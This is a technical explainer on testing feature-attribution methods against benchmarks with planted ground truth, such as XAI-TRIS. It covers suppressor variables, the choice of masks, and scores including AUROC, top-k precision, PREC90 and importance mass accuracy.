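# Testing attribution methods against known features with signal-detection and optimal-transport scores

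## Attribution maps, benchmarks with known answers and the two kinds of score

An attribution method gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a number for its importance to the model's output. Engineers and scientists use these methods, which belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI), to find out what a model relies on when its inner workings are too complicated to read directly. Researchers have never agreed on what "importance" means, so many methods compete and there is no obvious way to tell which of them is right. One way to test them is to build data in which the researcher decides beforehand which features matter, and then measure how closely a method's numbers match that answer. Researchers score the match with measures from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, or from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a heap of material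 into a new shape with the least effort.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Suppose the input is a grey image of 8 by 8 pixels, mostly random noise, with a faint four-pixel Tetris piece somewhere in it, shaped like a T or an L. The classifier receives the brightness of each pixel as one input feature, 64 in all. It returns a score for "T" and a score for "L", and the higher score is its answer. Training adjusts the classifier's weights on labelled images until its answers mostly match the labels. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a benchmark from images like these in *XAI-TRIS*.

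For one image and one trained classifier, an attribution method returns an attribution map of 64 numbers, one per pixel. People usually view the map as a heatmap, with bright spots where the values are high. Some methods return negative values for pixels that count against the chosen class. The benchmarks mostly take absolute values, so a large number means that the pixel matters but doesn't show whether it counts for or against the class.

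Four methods appear often. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input and takes the importance values from that model. SHAP, proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it is assigned to pixels.

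Engineers hope an attribution map will expose a classifier that gets right answers for a bad reason. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the X-rays come from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre, which stamps the time in the corner of its images. Since the cancer centre sees more cancer, the stamp predicts the diagnosis, and the network may learn to rely on it. Engineers who suspected this could test for it directly by comparing predictions with and without the stamp. But nobody can list every such artefact in advance, so they look at attribution maps. This works only if the map highlights the stamp when the network uses it.

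### Why a plausible map proves nothing

A bright T in LIME's output for a T image is not enough to show that LIME works. An edge filter, which marks abrupt changes in brightness, can also produce a bright T if the figure stands out well enough from the noise, and the filter has no access to the classifier.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this worry by replacing the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computing new maps at each stage. A method that reveals what a network has learned should give a very different map once the weights are random. Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird in the test photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomised. In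 a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples and did no better than guessing on new ones, yet for images of handwritten digits some methods still produced maps in which the digit was clearly visible. The plain gradient, which is the sensitivity of the output to each pixel, passed both tests, with maps that changed a good deal.

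Under Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, so the method was at least partly sensitive to the network, but taking absolute values hides this change. Misleading attributions are also not limited to old methods or random networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that five popular methods highlight a watermark in a test image even when the classifier's training images contained none.

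So a map can look right without depending on the classifier, or look wrong and be correct. If a classifier has learned to use a timestamp, an accurate map will be bright in the corner and dark over the lungs, and a doctor will think it absurd. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement with human judgement is evidence only that a map is plausible, because people and models can reach the same prediction in different ways. They note that SmoothGrad was promoted for its less noisy, more readable maps, though nobody had shown that a correct map should be smooth.

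Ordinary photographs are of limited use for testing attribution methods, even when each object is carefully outlined. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) recall that image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have reported a herd of sheep on an empty green hillside. Such a classifier relies on the grass, so scoring an attribution method against an outline of the cow would penalise it for correctly highlighting the grass.

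When the correct attribution is unknown, researchers often use a faithfulness test, in which they change or remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Arras and colleagues object that an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response may be an artefact of the damage. Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample in which a classifier answers "yes" if either of two features is present, and both are. Removing one doesn't change the answer, so the test would count that feature as useless, although it's half of the reason for the answer.

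### Planting the answer

Researchers can instead make the data themselves. For the T and L images, the researcher generates noise, chooses a shape and its position, and adds the shape to the noise with a weight α between 0 and 1. The noise gets weight 1 − α, so a small α makes the shape faint and the problem hard. Because the researcher placed the shape, they know which pixels it occupies. These pixels make up the ground-truth mask, written F+, which serves as the answer key for that image.

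Next, the researcher needs an accurate classifier. The noise on its own carries no information about whether the label is T or L, so a classifier that does well on new images must be using the figure. One that guesses may be using anything or nothing, so there would be little sense in scoring its maps against the mask. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, for instance, required at least 80% accuracy on test images before continuing. The attribution method then produces a map for each test image, and a score compares the map with the mask. The researcher also scores a few baseline maps, such as random numbers or the output of an edge filter. If LIME scores no better than the edge filter, its access to the classifier gave it no advantage on that problem.

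The same reasoning can work with real photographs if they are relabelled and altered. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of pairs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels effectively at random, so the birds themselves were useless for predicting the label. They then altered every photograph in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark. A classifier that didn't use the alteration could not beat chance in the long run. Seventy per cent of their classifiers scored above 95% on test images, so those classifiers were almost certainly relying on the alteration.

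A classifier with high accuracy must be using the planted figure, but not necessarily every pixel of it. Three pixels may be enough to tell a T from an L in a given position. The classifier may also use pixels outside the figure. When neighbouring noise pixels are similar, a good classifier can use background pixels to cancel the noise that lies over the figure. Such pixels are suppressor variables, features that the model uses even though they are unrelated to the label. Both possibilities affect which pixels belong in the mask.

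Researchers have built benchmarks with known answers in several ways. One early dataset consisted of synthetic flowers that differed in the colour of a petal or stem. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models knowing in advance which features would matter more to one than to another. Arras and colleagues paired computer-rendered scenes of three to ten solid shapes with questions about them. The question determines which object matters, so the same image can have several different masks. *XAI-Units*, a 2025 toolkit, constructs the models as well as the data, so its designers can work out the correct attributions from the model's formula.

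### True and false positives among pixels

An attribution map contains graded values, while a mask contains only yes or no. The simplest way to compare them is to choose a threshold and treat every pixel above it as marked important by the method. Marked pixels inside the mask are true positives, and those outside it are false positives. Unmarked pixels inside the mask are false negatives, or misses, and those outside it are true negatives.

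Suppose an image contains a T, so that the mask holds 4 of the 64 pixels, and the map has 5 pixels above the threshold, 3 of them on the T.

| | On the T (4 pixels) | Elsewhere (60 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 3 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Below the threshold | 1 false negative | 58 true negatives |

Precision is the share of marked pixels that are in the mask, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the mask that the method marked, 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Specificity is the share of pixels outside the mask that the method left unmarked, 58 out of 60, or about 0.97.

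The specificity is misleadingly high, as it nearly always is when the shape is small and the background large. If we lower the threshold until the map marks the whole T and six background pixels, recall rises to 1 and specificity is still 0.90, but precision drops to 0.40 because most of the marked pixels are now noise. The threshold is also arbitrary, so the scores used in practice either fix it by a rule or combine the results from all thresholds.

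False positives are more serious than misses. A missed pixel may not be an error, since the classifier may not have used it. But a person reading the map would take a bright pixel in the background to be connected with the label, and it may not be. In *EXACT*, a proposal for a shared benchmarking platform, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer scores that penalize false-positive attribution heavily and misses lightly.

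### Two questions about a map

Signal-detection scores use these counts to measure whether a map picks out the true features from the rest, but the counts don't record where the errors are. Suppose the T is in the top-left corner of the image. One map places all its importance in a perfect T shape two rows too low, and another places it in a T shape in the bottom-right corner. Neither map has any true positives, so both have a precision and a recall of zero. Yet a person using the first map would find the figure at once, while a person using the second would search in the wrong part of the image. A score that separates the maps has to measure how far the misplaced importance lies from the true features, which is two pixels in the first map and nearly eight in the second. Optimal transport provides a general way to calculate such distances when the importance is spread unevenly over many pixels.

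The answers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose that each of the T's four pixels has importance 2 and each of the other 60 pixels has importance 1. The T's pixels have the four highest values, so the map is a perfect detector. But 60 of its 68 units of importance (88%) lie outside the T, many of them far from it.

Vision researchers used both kinds of score to test predictions of where people look in a picture long before either was applied to attribution maps. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight of the scores used in that field. One was the area under the ROC curve, which comes from signal detection and summarises the trade-off between true and false positives. Another was the earth mover's distance, a transport cost from image matching and retrieval. They found that different scores ranked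 the same eye-movement models differently, partly because the scores vary in how they treat false positives, misses and spatial errors.

Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), generated images of cell-like shapes with a mask for each and compared nine attribution methods by precision, recall and ROC curves. Wilming, Budding and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021; published in *Machine Learning* in 2022), designed small images containing suppressor variables and scored attribution methods on them by the area under the ROC curve and by precision at 90% specificity. Clark, Wilming and Haufe added the optimal-transport score in *XAI-TRIS* (preprint June 2023; published in the same journal in 2024).

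Stefan Haufe, whose group works in Berlin, is an author of both papers, and also of *EXACT* and the 2026 work on whitening. Those two later works still score maps by both precision and transport cost, so the pairing is more one research group's habit than a standard in the field. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends the planted-answer idea to time series and tables. It omits transport cost, and its three scores are a version of the ROC area, the overlap between the map and the answer, and the information lost when one is used in place of the other.

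## Deciding which features count as correct

Every score compares an attribution map with the ground-truth mask, so errors in the mask cause errors in the score. A good classifier may use pixels outside the shape and ignore some inside it, so the shape's location alone doesn't determine the correct mask. Whether a map should get credit for highlighting either kind of pixel depends on what it means for a feature to be important.

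Wilming and colleagues distinguish two meanings. Under the data-based definition, a feature is important if its value has a statistical relationship with the label:

F+dep = {d : X_d and Y are not independent}

Here X_d is the value of feature d and Y is the label. They are independent if learning the value of X_d doesn't change the probability of any label. Checking this doesn't require training a classifier. Under the model-based definition, a feature is important if it influences the classifier's output. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, F+model is the set of features with non-zero weights. Wilming and colleagues don't attempt a precise definition for more complex models.

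They use the data-based definition for their own mask and treat it as an upper limit, so a map should highlight only features in F+dep but doesn't have to highlight all of them.

### A useful feature with no link to the label

The two definitions can disagree even in a problem with two features. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let z be a signal equal to the label. The first feature measures the signal with some noise η added, and the second measures only the noise:

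x1 = z + η
x2 = η
y = z

The noise has nothing to do with the label. Now take a linear model with weights (1, −1):

1·x1 − 1·x2 = (z + η) − η = z = y

The model recovers the label perfectly, which it could not do from x1 alone. If x1 is 0.5, for example, the label could be +1 with noise of −0.5 or −1 with noise of 1.5, and the model needs x2 to distinguish the two cases. But x2 alone gives no information about the label, because the noise has the same distribution for both labels. So F+dep contains only x1, while F+model contains both features. The feature x2 is a suppressor variable because it is independent of the label but becomes dependent on it once x1 is known.

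A suppressor can even get the larger weight. If the noise enters the first feature at double strength, so that x1 = z + 2η, the correct weights are (1, −2). Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore doesn't remove suppressors.

Wilming and colleagues give the example of a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in men and women. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, so a model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to sex.

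Unlike a suppressor, the timestamp on the cancer centre's X-rays predicts the diagnosis in the training images, so it is related to the label and belongs in F+dep. A benchmark can therefore leave suppressors out of the mask and still reward methods that expose this kind of shortcut. But a map shows a high number for both, so the reader can't tell from the number whether a feature is a suppressor or a shortcut.

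In real data the second feature rarely contains exactly the same noise as the first. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed the case where the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s1 and s2, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to −c·s1/s2. The suppressor, x2, has zero weight only when c is zero. They derived formulas for what common attribution methods return on this classifier. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient all give x2 some importance whenever the noise is correlated. Faithfulness tests do too, because removing x2 makes the predictions worse.

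A few methods give x2 exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the simple example the output is z, which has zero covariance with η. Pattern succeeds because it uses the statistics of the data as well as the model's weights.

### Should the mask include suppressors?

One reason to leave suppressors out is that people who hear that a feature was important for a diagnosis usually assume it is related to the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that nearly every advertised use of attribution methods depends on this assumption. A scientist looking for unknown causes of a disease would waste time on a suppressor. A regulator might find that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex and call the model biased, when the model may be using that information to remove the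 effect of sex from another feature. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They call this a necessary condition, not a full definition of a correct explanation.

However, an attribution map is supposed to describe a model, and this model's formula contains x2. If x2 is set to zero, the output becomes z + η, which has the wrong sign whenever the noise has the opposite sign to the signal and a larger magnitude. An engineer who deleted x2 because a map showed it as unimportant would break the classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects more generally that the true explanation depends on both the input and the model, while a comparison with a fixed location in the image leaves out the model.

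Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between two versions of Shapley values depends on the use. The interventional version breaks the links between features, so it credits only those that appear in the model's formula. The observational version keeps the links and spreads credit among correlated features. For a model of loan defaults, the researchers set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant. They also used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of those 40 genes.

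The observational version also credits suppressors, so it does not follow the data-based definition. In the two-feature example, a Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can become known. If x2 comes first, the expected output doesn't change, because x2 alone carries no information about z. If x2 comes after x1, the expected output changes from the best guess based on x1 to the exact value of z. The value for x2 is half of that change, which is usually not zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues find the same in their noisier version of the example. Neither the observational nor the interventional version would fit a mask that excludes suppressors. The dispute between the two is still open, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reports that one camp recommends the interventional version for almost everything, while the other objects that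 it evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur.

The data-based definition can penalize a map that reports the model's weights exactly. If we add a third feature, x3, that is an exact copy of the signal, a model with weights (1, −1, 0) is still perfect, even though it ignores x3. But the data-based mask contains x1 and x3, so a map of the model's weights would have one false positive (x2) and one miss (x3).

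The model-based argument has a weak point too, because the word "use" is unclear here. When the noise rises in the data, x1 and x2 rise together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues point out that the output in such an example is statistically independent of x2, the suppressor, and they question what it means to say that the model bases its decision on the suppressor. Changing x2 affects the output only if x1 is left alone, as can happen when the sensor that measures x2 fails.

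So I would not call either definition wrong. Haufe and colleagues themselves grant that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses.

But they test different things, which affects how to read a low score. Against a data-based mask, half the importance in the map (1, −1) counts as false positives, even though the map matches the model's formula exactly. The low score is evidence that readers would be misled if they took the highlighted features to be linked to the label, but not that the method misreported the model.

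### How XAI-TRIS builds its images

Wilming and colleagues turned the two-feature example into 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal is two blobs, in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A second pattern, the distractor, covers the upper-left and upper-right corners, and its strength varies randomly from image to image. A linear classifier can read the distractor's strength from the upper right, where there is no signal, and subtract it from the upper left. The mask contains only the two signal blobs, so any importance assigned to the right half counts as a false positive.

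*XAI-TRIS* extends this to problems that no linear classifier can solve. In its main version, Clark and colleagues generate 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each dataset. A T or an L consists of four square blocks, usually 8 pixels wide, with slightly blurred edges. They combine the shape with the background in one of two ways:

additive: image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background
multiplicative: image = (1 − α × shape) × background

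Additive mixing makes the pixels under the shape brighter on average. Multiplicative mixing scales the background down wherever the shape lies. If the background is zero-mean noise, those pixels still average zero but vary less. A linear classifier can't detect this difference in spread, but the pixels are still related to the label under the data-based definition, which covers any kind of dependence.

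The three backgrounds are white noise, correlated noise, and grey crops of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. White noise is drawn separately for each pixel, so one pixel gives no information about the noise in another. Clark and colleagues create the correlated noise by smoothing, which makes neighbouring pixels similar. This creates the suppressors. A pixel on the edge of the T contains signal plus noise, like x1, and a pixel just outside it contains nearly the same noise without the signal, like x2. Comparing results on white and correlated noise therefore gives an idea of how much suppressors affect the maps.

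The classifier has to solve one of four tasks.

| Task | Mixing | How the classes differ | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | Additive | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | The places of both shapes |
| MULT | Multiplicative | As in LIN | The places of both shapes |
| RIGID | Additive | A T or an L, shifted at random and turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | The shape in that image |
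| XOR | Additive | Both shapes in every image, with equal or opposite signs | Both shapes |

Under the basic rule, a pixel is in the mask if the shape's value there is not zero after blurring and any shift or rotation. Clark and colleagues cut off the blur where it falls below 5% of the maximum, because otherwise the shape would spread over the whole image.

For LIN and MULT, the mask also includes the place where the other shape would have been. Take an image with an L at the bottom right. Its top-left corner contains only background noise, but this is informative because a T would have been there if the image belonged to the other class. A classifier could reach the right answer by checking only that corner. An accurate map of that classifier would highlight the corner, and all of it would count as false if the mask contained only the L. Including both places in the mask makes it count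 as correct.

This reasoning doesn't apply to RIGID, where the shapes have no fixed positions, so each image needs a mask that matches where the shape is.

### A task in which no pixel is informative by itself

In XOR, each shape is either bright (added to the background) or dark (subtracted from it), and the four combinations are equally common.

| T | L | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0 |
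| Dark | Dark | 0 |
| Bright | Dark | 1 |
| Dark | Bright | 1 |

In both classes, the T is bright half the time and dark half the time. Each pixel in the T therefore has the same distribution of values across classes, and its value gives no information about the label. The same argument applies to each pixel in the L. Background pixels contain only noise, which is unrelated to the label. So every pixel in the image is independent of the label, and F+dep is empty.

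By the argument above, the XOR mask does not agree with the data-based definition of Wilming and colleagues, although Clark and colleagues state that it does. They also give a looser condition that does justify the mask, under which a feature may count as important if it is associated with the label "by construction". The researcher used the label to decide the signs of the two shapes, and a classifier can recover the label by looking at one pixel from each. That is a good reason to include both shapes in the mask, but it depends on knowing how the images were made. No test of single pixels against the label would have found this association.

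Wilming and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They mention artificial cases in which a feature has a structural link to the label but no statistical one, though they considered these rather irrelevant in practice. They also warn that when objects of different classes can occupy the same places, the information may lie in the relations between pixels. RIGID comes close to this, since away from the image's edges a pixel is as likely to be part of a T as of an L.

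XOR also complicates the argument against suppressors. Like x2, a pixel in the T is independent of the label by itself but informative once a pixel in the L is known. A rule that excludes suppressors because they have no individual link to the label would therefore exclude every useful pixel in XOR. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the data were generated, since the label helps determine the signs of the shapes but plays no part in generating the noise. Researchers know this for synthetic data but usually not for real data.

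### Classifiers that use only part of the mask

Even a well-justified mask shows only which features a classifier could use. In LIN, one classifier may rely on the T, another on the L, and a third on one block of each, and all three may be equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to 100% accuracy on its training data and found that it used the planted objects at the edge of the image but ignored those in the centre.

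Suppose the classifier uses only the T, and one method's map highlights the T while another's highlights both shapes. The first map is correct, but a score that requires highlighting the whole mask would rank the second higher. Clark and colleagues accept that a map of the subset the classifier actually used must count as equally correct, and they chose scores that penalise missing pixels lightly. The accurate map therefore avoids a bad score, but the error in the other map goes undetected because these scores still count importance on an unused part of the mask as correct.

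If the planted shapes contain more information than the task needs, a model can reach high accuracy with many different subsets of their pixels, so high accuracy doesn't show which pixels it uses. A researcher could make the task harder until every pixel is needed, but would have difficulty showing that they had succeeded.

### Deriving the answer from the model

The subset problem disappears if the researcher knows what the model computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore set the weights of small neural networks by hand and pair each network with a matching dataset. They compare the pairs to unit tests in software, which check one behaviour at a time.

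In one pair, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of another feature, as when a client's age group changes how much their salary matters for a credit score. In another, one feature cancels the effect of another. A normal temperature usually suggests a lower risk of death, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In a third network, certain inputs add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. The researchers therefore know from the formula that any importance these inputs receive is an error.

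Knowing the formula doesn't always determine how much importance each feature should get. For a feature with weight 2 and value 0, the gradient gives an importance of 2, while Integrated Gradients, starting from an input of all zeros, gives 0. Both numbers follow correctly from the formula. In one such case, Lee and colleagues argue that a heart rate of zero is highly relevant to a diagnosis, so a method should give it some importance. For two of their tests, including the one for arbitrary logical formulas, they provide no correct attributions and use other measures. For their image tests, they return to a mask of the foreground object and expect a well-trained model to rely on that object, so the subset problem applies there too.

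The larger drawback of hand-built networks is that trained networks can behave quite differently, so a method might work well on one kind and badly on the other. Lee and colleagues provide trained versions of their models for comparison, but the exact answers are known only for the hand-built ones.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, from September 2026, keeps the trained network and finds the answer by experiment. Its starting point is FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds that Hesse and colleagues made from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Because a program draws each bird, it can draw the same bird without its wings and fill in the background behind them. The importance of part j is the resulting change in the model's output:

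g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If the score for the correct species falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the wings are removed, the wings get an importance of 0.6, and every pixel in them gets that value. Faithfulness tests work similarly, but here the training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extend this procedure from colour pictures to silhouettes, time series and tables. For a time series, they trace the bird's outline and record its distance from a central point. To see how removing a part changes the series, they erase it from the picture and trace the outline again. For a table, they lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record the change in output. The network's own behaviour determines which features count as correct, so the network doesn't have to be accurate. Their time-series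 model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.63, so it would be a poor test case for a data-based mask.

Zhou and colleagues' objection to faithfulness tests still applies, though, because if either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the species, both get an importance of zero. Training on incomplete birds may make this more common, since it encourages the network not to rely on any particular part. The procedure also favours methods that resemble it. A method that removed the same parts and recorded the same drops would score perfectly by definition. In the tables, where the change is a single small step, the answer is close to a multiple of the gradient. Suppressors also count as important, since setting x2 to zero in the earlier example changes the output by η.

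A third group returned to hand-built models but made them larger. In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) built image classifiers for which they can calculate each input's contribution exactly. The models include convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another. The group describes the reference answers in many earlier benchmarks as guesses.

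Some of their findings concern errors that a data-based mask could hide. The attribution methods they tested highlighted every instance of a concept in an image, even when only some contributed to the output. If the mask included every instance, the resulting map would look faultless. The methods also failed to show when an input belonged to a class because some feature was absent, the situation that led Clark and colleagues to put both shapes in the mask for LIN. An exact answer can reveal these errors because it is based on what this model did with this image. It can't show how often they occur in trained networks, where that answer can't be calculated.

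## Scoring a map as a detector: ROC area, precision and importance inside the mask

The map of a T in the first example had a precision of 0.60, but only at one arbitrary threshold. Most detection scores avoid relying on a single threshold by ranking the pixels from most to least important. Suppose the T's four pixels rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th out of 64 in this map.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

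To draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, we start with the threshold above the highest value, so that the map marks nothing, and then lower it past one pixel at a time. After each step, we plot recall (the share of the T marked so far) against the false-positive rate (the share of the background marked so far, or one minus the specificity). Each T pixel moves the curve up by 1/4, and each background pixel moves it right by 1/60.

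In the example, the line rises to 0.50, goes one step right, rises to 0.75, goes five steps right, rises to 1 and runs along the top for the remaining 54 steps. The area under it is

(1 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.75 + 54 × 1) / 60 = 0.97

This area is the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random mask pixel has more importance than a random background pixel, so it can also be worked out by comparing pairs:

AUROC = (pairs won by the mask pixel + half of the ties) / (all pairs)

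There are 4 × 60 = 240 pairs of one T pixel and one background pixel. One background pixel outranks the T's third pixel and six outrank its fourth, so the T pixel ranks higher in the other 233 pairs, and 233/240 is again 0.97.

A map that ranks every mask pixel above every background pixel has an AUROC of 1. A map of random values has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a map with the same value everywhere gets exactly 0.5 because every mask pixel ties with every background pixel. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so squaring non-negative importance values doesn't change it.

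### Small masks and a flattering ROC area

The T in this example covers a sixteenth of the image, and the figures in larger benchmarks can cover much less. In the RIGID task of Clark and colleagues, where the shape moves and rotates from image to image, the blocks are 4 pixels wide, so the figure covers 64 of the 4,096 pixels (1.6%) before blurring.

Suppose a map of such an image ranks 200 background pixels above all 64 figure pixels and the rest of the background below them. Each figure pixel still ranks above 3,832 of the 4,032 background pixels, so the AUROC is 3832/4032 ≈ 0.95. But the 200 brightest pixels in the heatmap are all false positives covering about three times the area of the figure, so a person looking at the bright areas would miss the figure.

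Top-k precision exposes the problem. It marks the k highest-valued pixels, where k is the size of the mask, and gives the share of them that lie in the mask:

top-k precision = (mask pixels among the k highest) / k

For the map with 200 misplaced pixels, none of the top 64 is on the figure, so the score is 0. For the small T, three of the top four pixels are on the T, so the score is 0.75. Because the number of marked pixels equals the number of mask pixels, there are as many false positives as misses, and precision equals recall. The score doesn't depend on the order of pixels within the top k or below it, so when k is 64, a mask pixel ranked 65th counts no more than one ranked last.

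Average precision uses the whole order. As the threshold falls, the researcher records the precision at each step and weights it by the rise in recall:

average precision = Σ P_i × (R_i − R_(i−1))

Here P_i and R_i are the precision and recall at step i. Recall rises only when the threshold passes a mask pixel, so without ties the average precision is the mean of the precision at those steps. For the small T it is the mean of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/10, which is 0.79. If the 64 figure pixels in the RIGID example rank straight after the 200 background pixels, the average precision is 0.13.

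Chance levels also differ between the scores. A map of random numbers has an expected top-k precision equal to the mask's share of the image, which is 0.016 for the RIGID figure. Its expected average precision is slightly higher, at about 0.018. A score of 0.13 is therefore poor but well above chance, which is fair because the map places the whole figure in the top 7% of pixels.

Wilming and colleagues added average precision as a metric in a second version of their experiment on suppressor variables. They removed the signal's lower-left blob and kept the upper-left one, which the distractor covers completely. The mask then had 8 pixels, with 56 outside it, an imbalance that they say biases AUROC towards high values. For the methods that suppressors mislead, precision at 90% specificity and average precision fell more sharply than AUROC did.

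A random map gets an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the size of the mask, so "biased" is a little misleading. But the mask's size does affect how many false positives a map with a given AUROC can have. A false-positive rate of 5% means three bright pixels outside the mask when the background has 60 pixels, and about 200 when it has 4,032.

### Precision at 90% specificity, as worded

Wilming and colleagues define PREC90 as the precision at the lowest threshold that keeps specificity at or above 90%. Because of the subset problem, they wanted to penalize misses much less than false positives. They argue that a high threshold achieves this because mask pixels with low importance then don't affect the score.

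The rule has an odd consequence when all the values in a map are different. At 90% specificity, up to a tenth of the background may lie above the threshold, and the lowest such threshold always uses up this allowance. For the RIGID figure, a tenth of 4,032 is 403 pixels after rounding down. Even if the map ranks all 64 figure pixels first, the threshold continues down through another 403 pixels of background, so the precision is

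64 / (64 + 403) = 0.14

No map with distinct values can do better. The map with 200 background pixels on top also scores 0.14, because those 200 fit within the allowance. In the small example, the allowance is 6 of 60 background pixels, so the map that ranks its T pixels 1, 2, 4 and 10 scores 4/10, the same as a perfect order.

The ceiling also depends on the mask. Two unblurred shapes with blocks 8 pixels wide, as in the LIN task, cover 512 pixels, so the ceiling is 512/870, or 0.59. With 8 mask pixels out of 64, it is 8/13, or 0.62. A PREC90 of 0.14 may therefore be the best possible result on one task but a poor one on another. Raising the required specificity to 99% would lift the ceiling for the RIGID figure to 64/104, or 0.62.

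More seriously, the rule works against its purpose. Without ties, the number of false positives is the same for every map of a given image. Call it m. The score is then

PREC90 = hits / (hits + m)

where hits are the mask pixels above the threshold. Only the hits can vary, so the score falls when the map misses part of the mask, and false positives matter only if they push mask pixels below the threshold. It is recall at a 10% false-positive rate on a different scale.

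Tied background values change this result. If the figure pixels have positive values and the whole background is exactly zero, lowering the threshold to zero would mark all 4,032 background pixels. The threshold therefore stops just above zero, and the precision is 1. Two maps that look identical on a screen would score 1 and 0.14 if the first had a background of exact zeros and the second had a background of tiny, varying values.

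Wilming and colleagues probably did not compute exactly what they describe. They report near-perfect performance for their best methods on 8-by-8 images, but the score as described could reach only about 0.8 with a 16-pixel mask. A caption also gives the specificity as "≈ 90%". The README for the experiments' public code, braindatalab's *Scrutinizing XAI with linear ground-truth data* (2021), gives the name of the evaluation script but not the threshold rule.

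A default setting in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, could account for the difference. Its ROC function leaves out thresholds that lie in the middle of a straight stretch of the curve. For a perfect order, the curve goes straight up and then straight across, so the only threshold left with a specificity of at least 90% and full recall is the one at the corner, where precision is 1. Checking the code for this setting is a useful first step when comparing new PREC90 figures with published ones.

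### Importance mass accuracy

Importance mass accuracy (IMA) needs no threshold. It is the share of all importance that falls inside the mask:

IMA = (sum of importance inside the mask) / (sum of importance over the whole image)

The fraction of a map's total importance that lies inside the mask is precision with fractional counts, where a pixel with importance 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a marked pixel. Importance inside the mask replaces true positives, and importance outside it replaces false positives. If every value in the map is 0 or 1, the fraction equals ordinary precision.

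Unlike the other scores, IMA depends on the importance values themselves, not just their order. The earlier map with importance 2 on each T pixel and 1 everywhere else has an AUROC of 1 but an IMA of only 8/68, or 0.12. Squaring the values would preserve their order but raise the IMA to 16/76, or 0.21. Raising them to the fourth power would give an IMA of 0.52. Multiplying every value by the same number has no effect, so researchers don't need to rescale maps before comparing them.

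When the mask is small, even a little importance spread across the background lowers IMA a lot. If each pixel of the RIGID figure has an importance of 1 and each background pixel has 0.01, the background would look black on a heatmap. But the 4,032 background pixels have a total importance of about 40, so the IMA is 64/104, or 0.61. That penalty is fair if someone will add up importance over regions of the image, since the background would distort their totals, but not if they only look for the brightest spots.

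IMA does not penalize misses. A map with all its importance on one mask pixel scores 1, as does a map that covers the whole mask evenly.

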